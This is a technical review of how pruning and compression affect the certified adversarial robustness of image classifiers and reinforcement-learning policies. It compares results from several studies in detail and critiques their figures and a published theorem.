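The main network has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. Li and colleagues chose it because it was the largest their complete verifier could handle on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The published version of the paper gives its size as 6.7 million parameters, but the listed layer sizes add up to about 670,000. About 30% of these are in the fully connected layers, which are not pruned, so a network that keeps 3% of its prunable weights still has about a third of all its weights.

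The three datasets are CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). The radius was 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 2/255 for the other two, with further tests at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The verifier, Beta-CROWN, uses branch and bound. It was run on 200 test images per dataset, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

Li and colleagues averaged their certified training results over five random seeds because the results varied noticeably between runs. They ran each adversarial training experiment only once.

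### Gains with certified training

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 after certified training.

| Pruning method | Remaining | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense network) | 100% | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Magnitude | 13% of weights | 61.0% | 50.1% |
| Magnitude, older stability penalty | 13% of weights | 58.6% | 46.3% |
| Magnitude, new stability penalty | 21% of weights | 62.2% | 51.2% |
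| Network slimming | 79% of channels | 59.2% | 47.5% |

All nine pruning variants in the study raised both accuracies on all three datasets, so there was no trade-off between them. The largest gains in certified accuracy were 5.4 points on FashionMNIST and 6.3 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, a second architecture improved from 42.4% to 49.6%, and the main network improved from 43.5% to 54.0% with a different certified training method.

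Li and colleagues report no attack accuracy for these networks, but the verification times suggest that the gain in verified accuracy comes from greater robustness. Verifying the dense network took 6.68 seconds per image on average, so if each timeout counts as 300 seconds, at most 2.2% of images timed out. The dense network's true robust accuracy on the test images would then be at most about 45%, well below the 51.2% proved for the best pruned network. This assumes that the verifier rarely stopped early for another reason, such as running out of memory.

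Most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from higher standard accuracy. The dense network is certified on 79.5% of the images it classifies correctly, and the best pruned network on 82.3%. If this share had stayed at 79.5%, certified accuracy would still have risen to 49.4%. A plausible explanation is that certified training penalises wide intervals, and in a dense network many unimportant weights widen them. Without those weights, the network can make the important ones larger for the same penalty.

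The new stability penalty adds only 1.1 points over plain magnitude pruning. Li and colleagues used weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights, with plain magnitude pruning but not with the stability penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the new penalty's effect. Their tables also include no dense network trained with a stability penalty, so they do not show how much the penalty would achieve without pruning.

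The dense baseline was weak as well. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 50.02% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius with an unpruned network, and Xiao and colleagues cite 53.89% for another. Li and colleagues explain that better published results come from much larger networks, which their complete verifier could not process. The experiment therefore shows that pruning improved particular small networks, but not that a pruned network is better than a larger dense one.

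### Gains with adversarial training

After adversarial training, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose much further, but the other two accuracies fell.

| Pruning method | Remaining | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense network) | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 s |
| Magnitude | 3% of weights | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 s |
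| Magnitude, new stability penalty | 3% of weights | 60.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% | 131 s |
| Network slimming | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 s |

The dense network's true robust accuracy is between 1.5% and 68.6%, and the slimmed network's is between 26.0% and 49.6%. These ranges overlap, so the slimmed network could be more robust, but only if the attack overstates the dense network's robustness by more than 19 points. In Xiao and colleagues' work, an adversarially trained network had an attack accuracy of 51.58% and a verified accuracy of 45.53% at the same radius, so the attack overstated its robustness by at most about six points.

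Nearly all of the dense network's missing certificates are probably failures of the verifier. The verifier took 279 seconds on average, close to its limit of 300, which suggests that most of the proofs ran out of time. Pruning made the proofs easier but probably made the network less robust. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and expressiveness. If every neuron were stable throughout an input's perturbation set, the network would be linear there, which would make it easy to verify but limit what it could represent.

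Attack accuracy fell less on the other datasets. On FashionMNIST, magnitude pruning with the new penalty raised certified accuracy from 1.5% to 41.5%, while attack accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.9%. On SVHN, the best result came from HYDRA, a compression method that learns which weights to keep. It raised certified accuracy from 2.0% to 41.5%, while attack accuracy fell from 89.2% to 82.7%.

Removing channels also saves time and memory during verification. With a faster, incomplete verifier, every three rounds of channel pruning roughly halved verification time for networks with certified training and cut it by 60% to 80% for those with adversarial training.

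### The larger radius

At ε = 8/255, pruning brought little benefit. After certified training, the dense network had a standard accuracy of 36.1% and a certified accuracy of 29.3%. Magnitude pruning with the new penalty raised these to 39.0% and 31.5%. (The paper's text gives the gain in certified accuracy as 2.9 points, but the table shows only 2.2.) With the older penalty, certified accuracy fell to 28.0%. The published version adds more methods, one of which also reduced certified accuracy, to 28.8%. The remaining methods gained between 0.1 and 1.0 points.

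An existing dense network had higher standard and certified accuracy than the best pruned network at this radius too. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which introduced the certified training method used in the main experiments, reports a seven-layer network with batch normalisation that reached a standard accuracy of 46.29% and a certified accuracy of 33.38%.

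The published version also includes a test on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255 and an incomplete verifier. Li and colleagues report "consistent improvements", with certified accuracy rising from 91.27% for the dense network to as much as 93.80%. These figures cannot be accuracies, because the same table lists the dense network's standard accuracy as 83.77%, and a network cannot be certified correct on more images than it classifies correctly. Both of the dense network's figures match, to two decimal places, the error rates in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*.

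If the pruned networks' figures are also error rates, pruning reduced certified accuracy from 8.73% to as little as 6.20%, and no method improved it. The attack figures in the table don't make sense under either reading, so the experiment is at best unreliable and does not show that the gains extend to larger datasets.

### Choosing the best of many networks

Li and colleagues verified every network that the pruning rounds produced and reported the one with the highest certified accuracy. They chose it using the same 200 images on which they measured its accuracy, which favours pruning because there were 16 pruned networks to choose from and only one dense network. If all 16 were really as good as the dense network, and each measurement had an independent random error of about one point, the best of them would still lead by about 1.8 points on average. An effect of this size could account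 for most of the gain at 8/255, but not for the 8.2-point gain at 2/255.

Averaging over five seeds before choosing the best round reduces this bias. When Li and colleagues instead chose the best round separately for each seed, certified accuracy rose from 51.2% to 51.8% for magnitude pruning with the new penalty, and from 46.3% to 48.6% with the older penalty. They found the best sparsity was similar across seeds. Choosing the sparsity on one set of images and measuring certified accuracy on another would be a cleaner test.

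The small test set adds further uncertainty. One image out of 200 is worth half a point, and the 95% margin of error for a certified accuracy of 43.0% is about plus or minus seven points. Differences between networks can be measured more precisely because all the networks were tested on the same images. For a single pair of networks, a gain of eight points could mean, for example, that 26 images gained a certificate and 10 lost one, which would be unlikely by chance. A gain of two points could easily be chance, since it could mean that 10 images gained a certificate and six lost one. Retraining with other seeds does not remove this error because the images stay the same.

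Li and colleagues report no difference on average between testing 200 images and 1,000. The gains at the small radius also appear on all three datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The ranking of the pruning methods is much less certain, because many differ by only one or two points.

### Certified lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018, is that a dense network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a "winning ticket", that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone from those initial weights. Li and colleagues extend the idea to "certified lottery tickets", subnetworks that match the dense network in both standard and certified accuracy.

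At the smaller radii, every pruning variant found such a subnetwork on every dataset after certified training. Li and colleagues say that most methods still did at 8/255, but only magnitude pruning with the new penalty found one that met their definition. The other eight variants all had lower standard accuracy than the dense network, though network slimming was only 0.2 points lower.

Matching a weak dense network is also a low standard. The experiments show that resetting weights to their initial values works better than continuing to train the existing ones, and that removing weights at random works badly. They do not show that the initial weights matter, which Li and colleagues could have tested by training the same subnetworks from new random values. In the 2022 version of the paper, they announced that certified lottery tickets exist, but the abstract published in 2023 mentions only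 their "possible existence".

### Stability training without heavy pruning

Xiao and colleagues' results show why a network with more certificates is not necessarily more robust. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. Both used sparse weights and adversarial training, but only one used the stability penalty.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average unstable neurons | 665.9 | 54.2 |
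| Standard accuracy | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Attack accuracy | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Certified accuracy | 7.09% | 20.27% |

The penalty nearly tripled certified accuracy. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to faster verification, which let more proofs finish within the 120-second limit. But the verifier found adversarial examples that limit the second network's true robust accuracy to at most 22.74%, whereas the first network's could be as high as 31.28%.

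They also removed ReLUs directly. If a ReLU was active for fewer than 10% of the training images, they replaced its output with zero. If it was inactive for fewer than 10%, they let its input pass through unchanged. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, this reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 502.7 to 278.2 and raised certified accuracy from 89.13% to 91.58%. Standard accuracy fell by 0.05 points.

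### Linearity grafting

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this idea to neurons with nonzero outputs. A neuron is easy to verify if its output is az + b for every input z, where a and b are constants, because it is then linear and the verifier never needs to split it or loosen its bounds. Ordinary neuron pruning is the special case in which a and b are both zero.

The method starts from an adversarially trained network. It ranks neurons by how often they are unstable and how much they affect the network's output, then replaces the ReLUs of those that are often unstable but have little effect. Further training adjusts the network's weights along with a and b for each replaced neuron. The results below use ℓ∞ perturbations and were verified with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

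| Test and network | ReLUs replaced | Unstable neurons | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1, seven layers | 0% | 31.27% | 99.29% | 97.14% | 0.10% |
| MNIST 0.1, seven layers | 50% | 5.85% | 98.68% | 92.73% | 82.30% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, four layers | 0% | 15.85% | 79.95% | 62.23% | 37.40% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, four layers | 50% | 5.36% | 74.08% | 58.76% | 50.40% |
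| CIFAR-10 2/255, seven layers | 0% | 17.75% | 84.90% | 68.10% | 1.30% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, seven layers | 50% | 4.32% | 62.23% | 47.73% | 39.12% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, four layers | 0% | 37.44% | 66.47% | 34.23% | 0.30% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, four layers | 80% | 4.93% | 46.76% | 27.25% | 14.90% |

Certified accuracy rises in every pair while accuracy under attack falls, as with pruning after adversarial training. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, grafting narrows the possible range for true robust accuracy from 1.30–68.10% to 39.12–47.73%, but probably lowers the true value.

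The choice of neurons matters more than whether they are made linear or set to zero. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, making half of the neurons linear gave a certified accuracy of 2.10% when they were chosen only for their small effect and 38.70% when they were chosen only for their instability. Combining the two criteria gave 39.12% and a higher standard accuracy. On the four-layer network, setting the same kind of neurons to zero gave 48.40%, two points less than making them linear.

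A comparison with certified training is more favourable to grafting. On the four-layer network at 2/255, grafting gave a certified accuracy of 50.40%, which was 2.85 points higher than with certified training, and a standard accuracy of 74.08% instead of 58.00%. The grafted network's certified accuracy is also higher than the other network's attack accuracy of 48.62%, which strongly suggests that the grafted network is more robust and not just easier to verify. Training took 1.13 hours instead of 16.26. However, the comparison covers one small network and one certified training method, and the certified figures come from 1,000 images while the attack figures come from the full test set.

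Grafting also made complete verification possible for a network with 17.2 million parameters, which had previously exhausted the verifier's 48 GB of memory. After grafting replaced half of the network's ReLUs, the verifier certified 28.30% of images, but standard accuracy fell from 90.68% to 62.62%.

The two methods can be combined. Deleting small weights from the grafted four-layer network raised certified accuracy from 50.40% to 52.50% and standard accuracy from 74.08% to 76.29%.

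More recent studies apply pruning to other problems and do not repeat the 2022 comparison. *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify robustness to changes in properties such as brightness and contrast. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) studies simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning.

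## Pruning to a fixed size

The 2022 results are for the network with the highest certified accuracy among many levels of sparsity. A developer fitting a network onto a phone or a drone has less choice of size because the device's memory is limited. Moderate pruning can raise certified accuracy, but a memory limit may require removing far more weights. Comparing the pruned network with the original dense one shows how much certified accuracy is lost, while a comparison with a small dense network of the permitted size shows whether compressing a large one was worthwhile.

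### HYDRA

Magnitude pruning assumes that the smallest weights matter least. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, instead search for the weights whose removal does the least harm to robustness. They start from a network that has already had robust training, with weights θ. A mask m contains a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to delete. The search looks for the mask that minimises

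the average of L(θ ⊙ m, x, y) over the training data, with at most k ones in m,

where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, k is the number of weights to keep, and L is a robust training loss. L can be a provable bound on the worst-case loss, for example, or a loss computed on noisy images for randomised smoothing.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, so the method gives every weight a numerical importance score. The network uses only the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, but training updates all the scores, so a weight that has dropped out can return. The weights themselves do not change during this step. Their initial scores are

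s = √(6/n) × θ / (largest absolute weight in the layer),

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. With n = 600 and a largest weight of 0.2, the weights 0.2, −0.1 and 0.02 start with scores of 0.1, −0.05 and 0.01. The search therefore begins with the same choice as magnitude pruning within each layer. If the network can keep only two of these weights and the loss is lower with 0.02 than with −0.1, training can move the third score past the second.

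The search lasts 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and removes the same share of weights from every layer. Fine-tuning then trains the remaining weights with the robust loss for another 100 epochs, starting from their existing values.

The table shows standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. The networks were trained with CROWN-IBP, an interval-based form of certified training, and certified with interval bounds. The small network has 0.21 million parameters and the large one has 2.46 million.

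| Weights removed | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, large | SVHN, small | SVHN, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 53.3% / 42.0% | 58.0% / 45.5% | 59.9% / 40.8% | 68.5% / 47.1% |
| 90% | 53.5% / 42.9% | 59.1% / 47.0% | 60.4% / 40.6% | 68.8% / 48.9% |
| 95% | 49.5% / 40.0% | 57.8% / 46.2% | 53.0% / 36.7% | 69.2% / 47.6% |
| 99% | 34.6% / 29.5% | 47.7% / 39.4% | 19.6% / 19.6% | 56.3% / 42.8% |

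Removing 90% of the weights barely reduces certified accuracy, and the large network can lose 95% with similarly little effect. At 99%, certified accuracy falls by between 4.3 and 21.2 points. At that level, the small SVHN network gives every image the same label, so its accuracy is 19.6%, the share of the most common digit in the test set. Its standard and certified accuracies are equal because perturbing an image never changes the label.

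The small gains from pruning 90% of the weights may not come from sparsity. In a separate test on the large CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy was 46.1% with either 10% or 90% of the weights removed, compared with 45.5% for the dense network. The pruned networks had 120 extra epochs of mask search and fine-tuning, which could explain why both improved by the same amount.

The safe level of pruning also depends on the training method. With MixTrain, which uses linear bounds, removing 90% of the weights raised the large CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy from 47.7% to 49.6% but lowered the small network's from 46.8% to 41.0%. Removing 99% reduced their certified accuracy to 35.3% and 24.9%, respectively.

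It is less clear how much the learned scores help. With CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, they were within half a point of magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% pruning, and 4.8 to 12.2 points ahead at 99%. But in Li and colleagues' rerun with the large SVHN network, magnitude pruning was better at every pruning level. The dense network had a certified accuracy of 48.99%. With 5% of the weights left, HYDRA reached 44.18% and magnitude pruning 45.56%; with 1% left, the figures were 44.14% and 47.47%. Magnitude pruning unexpectedly did better with fewer weights, which suggests that individual runs vary by a few points. In both studies, though, HYDRA loses between four and five points on this network at 99% pruning.

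### A large pruned network or a small dense one

Sehwag and colleagues' two network sizes allow a comparison between pruning a large network and training a small one that needs similar storage. At four bytes per parameter, the small dense network takes about 0.84 MB. The large network, after losing 95% of its weights, takes about 0.80 MB, of which 0.49 MB stores the remaining weights and 0.31 MB records their positions at one bit per original weight.

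On CIFAR-10, the pruned network has a certified accuracy of 46.2%, against 42.0% for the small dense one, and its standard accuracy is 4.5 points higher. On SVHN, its certified accuracy is 6.8 points higher and its standard accuracy 9.3 points higher. The large network has more layers and had more training, which may account for part of the difference. Pruning also requires training the large network first, and the scattered zeros it leaves save storage but often don't reduce computation.

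### VeriCompress

To save computation as well as storage, Kaur, Xiao and Salekin (2024), in *VeriCompress*, remove whole neurons and convolutional filters, and they do so without first training the dense network. The user chooses a large architecture, called the backbone, and the number of parameters that the final network may have. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the backbone random weights, and set entire filters and neurons to zero until the rest fit the parameter budget.
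2. Train with CROWN-IBP, slowly increasing ε. The zeroed filters and neurons also receive gradient updates, so they can become active again and the network can temporarily exceed its budget.
3. At regular intervals, rank the filters and neurons in each layer by the ℓ2 norm of their weights, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero to return to the budget.
4. After the last epoch, delete everything that is still zero.

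Filters are ranked within each layer because filters in different layers have different numbers of weights, so their norms are not comparable. Kaur and colleagues add no separate sparsity penalty. They found that certified training already leaves many more weights near zero than ordinary training does, which may also explain why HYDRA could remove 90% of weights with so little loss in performance.

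They report average gains over FaShapley, not over dense networks, of 15.1 points in standard accuracy and 9.8 points in certified accuracy. FaShapley is an earlier compression method that estimates each weight's contribution from its value and gradient. The table adds the dense results, again with standard accuracy first, for ε = 2/255 and interval certificates.

| Data and network | Parameters kept | FaShapley | VeriCompress | Dense |
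|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four layers | 50% | 46.7% / 36.9% | 52.1% / 42.2% | 54.3% / 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | 40% | 32.1% / 26.8% | 50.6% / 41.0% | 54.3% / 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 20% | 55.5% / 43.9% | 59.1% / 44.9% | 66.3% / 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 10% | 19.5% / 14.2% | 55.1% / 43.8% | 66.3% / 47.0% |
| SVHN, four layers | 50% | 49.5% / 37.2% | 57.8% / 38.8% | 60.0% / 41.4% |
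| SVHN, four layers | 30% | 41.9% / 32.3% | 54.9% / 37.5% | 60.0% / 41.4% |
| SVHN, seven layers | 20% | 60.1% / 43.6% | 68.7% / 49.4% | 73.8% / 55.4% |
| SVHN, seven layers | 15% | 39.0% / 32.0% | 66.9% / 47.7% | 73.8% / 55.4% |

VeriCompress loses an average of 5.5 points in standard accuracy and 3.5 points in certified accuracy compared with the dense networks. The losses are larger at the smaller size in every case.

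The average gain over FaShapley also depends heavily on the smaller sizes, where FaShapley does badly. The gain in certified accuracy averages 3.4 points at the larger size of each network and 16.2 points at the smaller size. HYDRA does even worse than FaShapley here, falling to 10.0% on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, which is no better than guessing. These HYDRA results are for removing whole filters and neurons, while those above are for removing individual weights. Kaur and colleagues took the baseline figures from the FaShapley paper because they could not reproduce its results with the published code, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

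The longer version of the paper, *VeriCompress* (2022), tests three more elaborate CIFAR-10 architectures. At about 20% of their original size, a ResNet, a DenseNet and a ResNeXt lose 1.9, 1.5 and 0.2 points of certified accuracy. At about 10%, they lose 4.5, 7.9 and 9.5 points. Certified accuracy can fall suddenly as a network shrinks. On a dataset for distinguishing pedestrians from similar-looking objects, it was 36.5% with all the parameters, 33.6% with 40% of them and 24.2% with 30%.

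The same paper's results show that a small dense network can be a better choice than a compressed large one. The dense four-layer network has 0.215 million parameters and certifies 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images. The ResNet compressed to 0.398 million parameters certifies 41.5%, and the ResNeXt compressed to 1.714 million certifies 37.2%. Both compressed networks also have lower standard accuracy. Removing entire filters from a large network therefore doesn't reliably give a better result than starting with a small one, although removing individual weights did in the HYDRA comparison.

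### Savings on a phone

Kaur and colleagues ran a dense network and two compressed networks on a Google Pixel 6. They list both compressed networks as 90% smaller than the dense one.

| Network | Storage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, dense | 68.8 MB | 6.4 ms |
| Seven layers, compressed | 13.7 MB | 3.5 ms |
| ResNet, dense | 16.9 MB | 4.54 ms |
| ResNet, compressed | 2.07 MB | 0.81 ms |

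The paper summarises this as five to eight times less memory and two to four times less inference time, but the measured times fell by factors of 1.8 and 5.6. The 13.7 MB reported for the compressed seven-layer network is also surprising, because a tenth of the parameters should take about 6.9 MB. The reported size is a better fit for the version that keeps 20% of the parameters.

Training took 3,400 seconds for the four-layer network and 7,500 seconds for the seven-layer one, between 36% and 40% of the time HYDRA and FaShapley needed. But training still uses the full backbone, so the training computer must have enough memory to hold it.

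### Pruning under randomised smoothing

Narrower intervals and stable neurons do not improve the certificate from randomised smoothing, which depends only on the noise level and the vote shares. Pruning can therefore increase the certified radius only if the network classifies noisy images more accurately afterwards.

Sehwag and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25 and an ℓ2 radius of 110/255, or about 0.43, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of about 2/255 on these images. At these settings, the method certifies an image only if it can show that the correct class receives at least 95.8% of the votes. The table gives HYDRA's standard and certified accuracy for VGG-16, which has 15.3 million parameters, and WRN-28-4, which has 6.1 million.

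| Weights removed | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | SVHN, VGG-16 | SVHN, WRN-28-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 82.1% / 61.1% | 85.7% / 63.3% | 92.8% / 60.1% | 92.7% / 62.2% |
| 90% | 83.4% / 60.7% | 85.6% / 63.0% | 92.7% / 59.9% | 92.8% / 62.3% |
| 95% | 83.1% / 59.9% | 84.5% / 62.5% | 92.4% / 59.3% | 93.1% / 62.0% |
| 99% | 77.1% / 54.4% | 78.2% / 56.0% | 91.4% / 58.6% | 91.8% / 59.6% |

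Certified accuracy changes by at most 0.4 points at 90% pruning and falls by 1.5 to 7.3 points at 99%. Magnitude pruning loses 8.2 to 17.2 points at 99%, so the choice of which weights to prune matters more at this level.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound on the pruned network's certified radius based on how many votes pruning changes. If the original network gives the top class a share p of the votes, and the pruned network disagrees with it on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the pruned network gives that class at least p − ζ. Its certified radius is then at least σ × Φ⁻¹(p − ζ), provided that p − ζ exceeds 0.5. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the original radius was 0.64. The pruned network's radius is at least 0.61 if the disagreement is 1%, and at least 0.42 if it is 10%. The true radius may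 be larger, since some of the changed votes may be corrections.

Ugare and colleagues use the bound to certify modified networks up to 4.1 times faster than certifying them from scratch. Estimating a small disagreement takes fewer samples than estimating a vote share near 50%. After they removed the smallest 10% of the weights, the estimated upper limit on disagreement averaged 1.0% for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.8% for an ImageNet network, with σ = 1. These figures cover only light pruning, and the bound may provide no guarantee if heavy pruning changes many more votes.

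Any retraining after pruning should therefore include noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base network is trained only on clean images. Its experiments do not involve pruning, but fine-tuning a pruned network only on clean images could cause the same problem.

Choosing which weights to remove can by itself make a network handle noise better. Sehwag and colleagues removed half the weights of an adversarially trained VGG-16, using the loss on noisy images to choose which ones, without fine-tuning. The pruned network had a certified accuracy of 63.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.1% for the dense network trained for smoothing. They did not report the adversarially trained network's certified accuracy before pruning, so the improvement due to pruning is unknown.

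### Pruning without retraining

If a network must switch between several sizes while in use, there may be no time to retrain it for each one. The loss then depends on how much pruning changes the class scores. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that if no class score changes by more than τ anywhere in the perturbation set, the margin changes by at most 2τ. If a dense network has a proven margin of 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the pruned network's margin is at least 0.3, so the certificate still holds. If τ is 0.3, the lower bound on the margin falls to −0.1 and the certificate does not carry over. The paper verifies the smaller network and uses the theorem to transfer the result to the original.

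In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) measured the loss in accuracy for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with SABR, a method that propagates small boxes around adversarial examples. They also proposed CACTUS, which trains the full network together with a temporarily pruned copy. For each batch of images, CACTUS removes a random 25% to 75% of the weights to make the copy, then averages the training losses of the two versions. The table shows standard and certified accuracy after pruning, without retraining. They used α,β-CROWN to certify the networks.

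| Removed | SABR, 2/255 | CACTUS, 2/255 | SABR, 8/255 | CACTUS, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.21% / 62.83% | 78.29% / 61.90% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 51.97% / 34.76% |
| 50%, single weights | 78.14% / 58.08% | 79.13% / 63.16% | 51.65% / 34.52% | 52.18% / 34.74% |
| 50%, whole structures | 76.32% / 56.87% | 78.03% / 62.57% | 51.27% / 33.62% | 51.92% / 34.25% |
| 70%, single weights | 73.31% / 57.27% | 79.30% / 64.74% | 49.96% / 31.73% | 51.94% / 32.46% |
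| 70%, whole structures | 71.62% / 54.92% | 76.37% / 61.63% | 46.20% / 22.38% | 50.76% / 30.41% |

Every form of pruning lowers the SABR network's certified accuracy, and removing whole structures, such as filters, lowers it more than removing the same share of individual weights. The largest drop is 12.75 points, at ε = 8/255. Retraining seems to prevent most of this loss. When Xu and Singh applied Li and colleagues' pruning method, which includes retraining, certified accuracy at 70% sparsity rose from 61.26% to 61.88% at the smaller radius and from 30.44% to 30.56% at the larger one.

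CACTUS also avoids most of the loss, but training took 416 minutes instead of 296. Its advantage is clear when pruning removes 70% of the network in whole structures. When pruning removes single weights, the gain of 0.73 points at 8/255 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about one point.

Xu and Singh also report results at much higher sparsity. At ε = 2/255, the SABR network's certified accuracy was 32.45% at 90% sparsity, 26.78% at 95% and 15.67% at 99%. A steep decline is plausible without retraining, but the exact figures are doubtful. CACTUS's reported gain is exactly 2.78 points in four of the six high-sparsity comparisons. One SABR result for CIFAR-10 also matches the paper's result for an unpruned network on a different dataset, with both accuracies identical to two decimal places. Sehwag and colleagues' results are better evidence about 99% sparsity, although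 they include fine-tuning.

### Studies that measured only attack accuracy

Several other studies of pruning report no certificates. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed filters and layers from CIFAR-10 networks and fine-tuned them on clean images only. Removing filters raised a 56-layer ResNet's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method by 3.68 points but lowered a VGG-16 network's by 2.21 points. Since this attack takes only one step, even the gain is weak evidence of greater robustness.

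Sehwag and colleagues used a stronger attack, with 50 steps and ten restarts, on adversarially trained networks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, pruning with HYDRA reduced accuracy under attack from 51.9% to 49.5% at 90% sparsity and to 41.7% at 99%. A network trained from scratch at 99% sparsity reached only 24.6%. Removing half of the filters reduced accuracy under attack to 38.0%, a far larger drop than from removing 90% of the individual weights. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, accuracy under attack fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and to 13.0% at 99%.

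In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) argue that the complexity of these methods has made them difficult to compare fairly, and they retested them on a common benchmark. Xu and Singh cite this work as evidence that HYDRA may not be the best method in every setting.

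## A theorem that pruning cannot hurt, and its limits

In the experiments described so far, pruning sometimes raised certified accuracy and sometimes lowered it. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about reinforcement learning, and they write in the abstract that ["pruning never makes the policy less robust"]. They prove only that removing weights never increases a certain upper bound on the damage an attack can do. The network itself can become more sensitive to its input while that bound falls.

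### Policies that act on perturbed observations

In reinforcement learning, a policy repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. For a simulated robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, and the action might be the forces to apply at each joint. The value of a policy in a given state is the total reward expected from then on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

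*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theorem's setting. At every step, an attacker replaces the observed state with another one within distance ε. The policy acts on the false observation, but the environment responds according to the true state, as when a car with a wrong GPS position drives into a wall. The robustness gap is the policy's value without an attack minus its value under the worst attack. A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly, since any policy that ignores its observations has a gap of zero.

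Zhang and colleagues proved that the gap is at most α times the largest change an attacker can cause in the probability of any set of actions. Here α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)R, and R is the largest possible reward in absolute value.

### What the theorem bounds

Pedley and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 covers feedforward networks whose activation functions have finite Lipschitz constants. The policy must be Gaussian, meaning that the network outputs an average action and a fixed amount of random noise is added, or categorical, meaning that the network's scores become probabilities for a list of actions. The theorem states that

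robustness gap ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε,

where c is a constant that depends on the type of policy. For ReLU networks, L̃ is the product, over all layers, of the smaller of two norms of the weight matrix W:

‖W‖_F and √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞).

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values, and ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum.

The proof has four steps:

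1. Zhang and colleagues' theorem reduces the problem to bounding the change in the action probabilities.
2. That change is at most c times the change in the network's output.
3. The output changes by at most ε times the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the most by which it can stretch a vector, and neither of the two norms above is ever smaller.
4. Both norms depend only on the absolute values of the weights, so setting a weight to zero cannot increase them. L̃ therefore cannot increase either.

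The monotone quantity is thus L̃, which comes from weight norms. The theorem does not establish that the policy's actual sensitivity falls, or that the gap itself does. (For categorical policies, the constant c = 1/4 is also slightly too small. With two actions, changing the scores from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1) changes the probabilities by 0.050, while the stated limit is 0.035. A constant of √2/4 repairs the proof and leaves the argument about pruning intact.)

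The bound is also far too loose to be useful in the paper's experiments. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800R, but the total reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if c · L̃ · ε is below about 0.01. With the noise level in the experiments, c is about 4, so at the radius of 0.075 used for one of the robots, L̃ would have to be below 0.034. Since L̃ is at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant, the average action could then hardly change with the observations. The requirement is even stricter because perturbations are bounded in the ℓ2 norm in the proof but in ℓ∞ in the experiments.

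### A smaller bound on a more sensitive function

If a network has two hidden neurons that both copy the input, h₁ = h₂ = x, and its output is f(x) = h₁ − h₂, then the output is always 0. Deleting the weight on h₂ leaves f(x) = x, so the output varies with the input. The bounds still improve, because each of them treats the two terms in the original network as if they could add up instead of cancelling.

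If f is a policy's average action and the best action is always 0, no attack can lower the original policy's reward. After pruning, an attacker who changes the observation also changes the action, which lowers the reward. This contradicts the abstract's wording but not the theorem.

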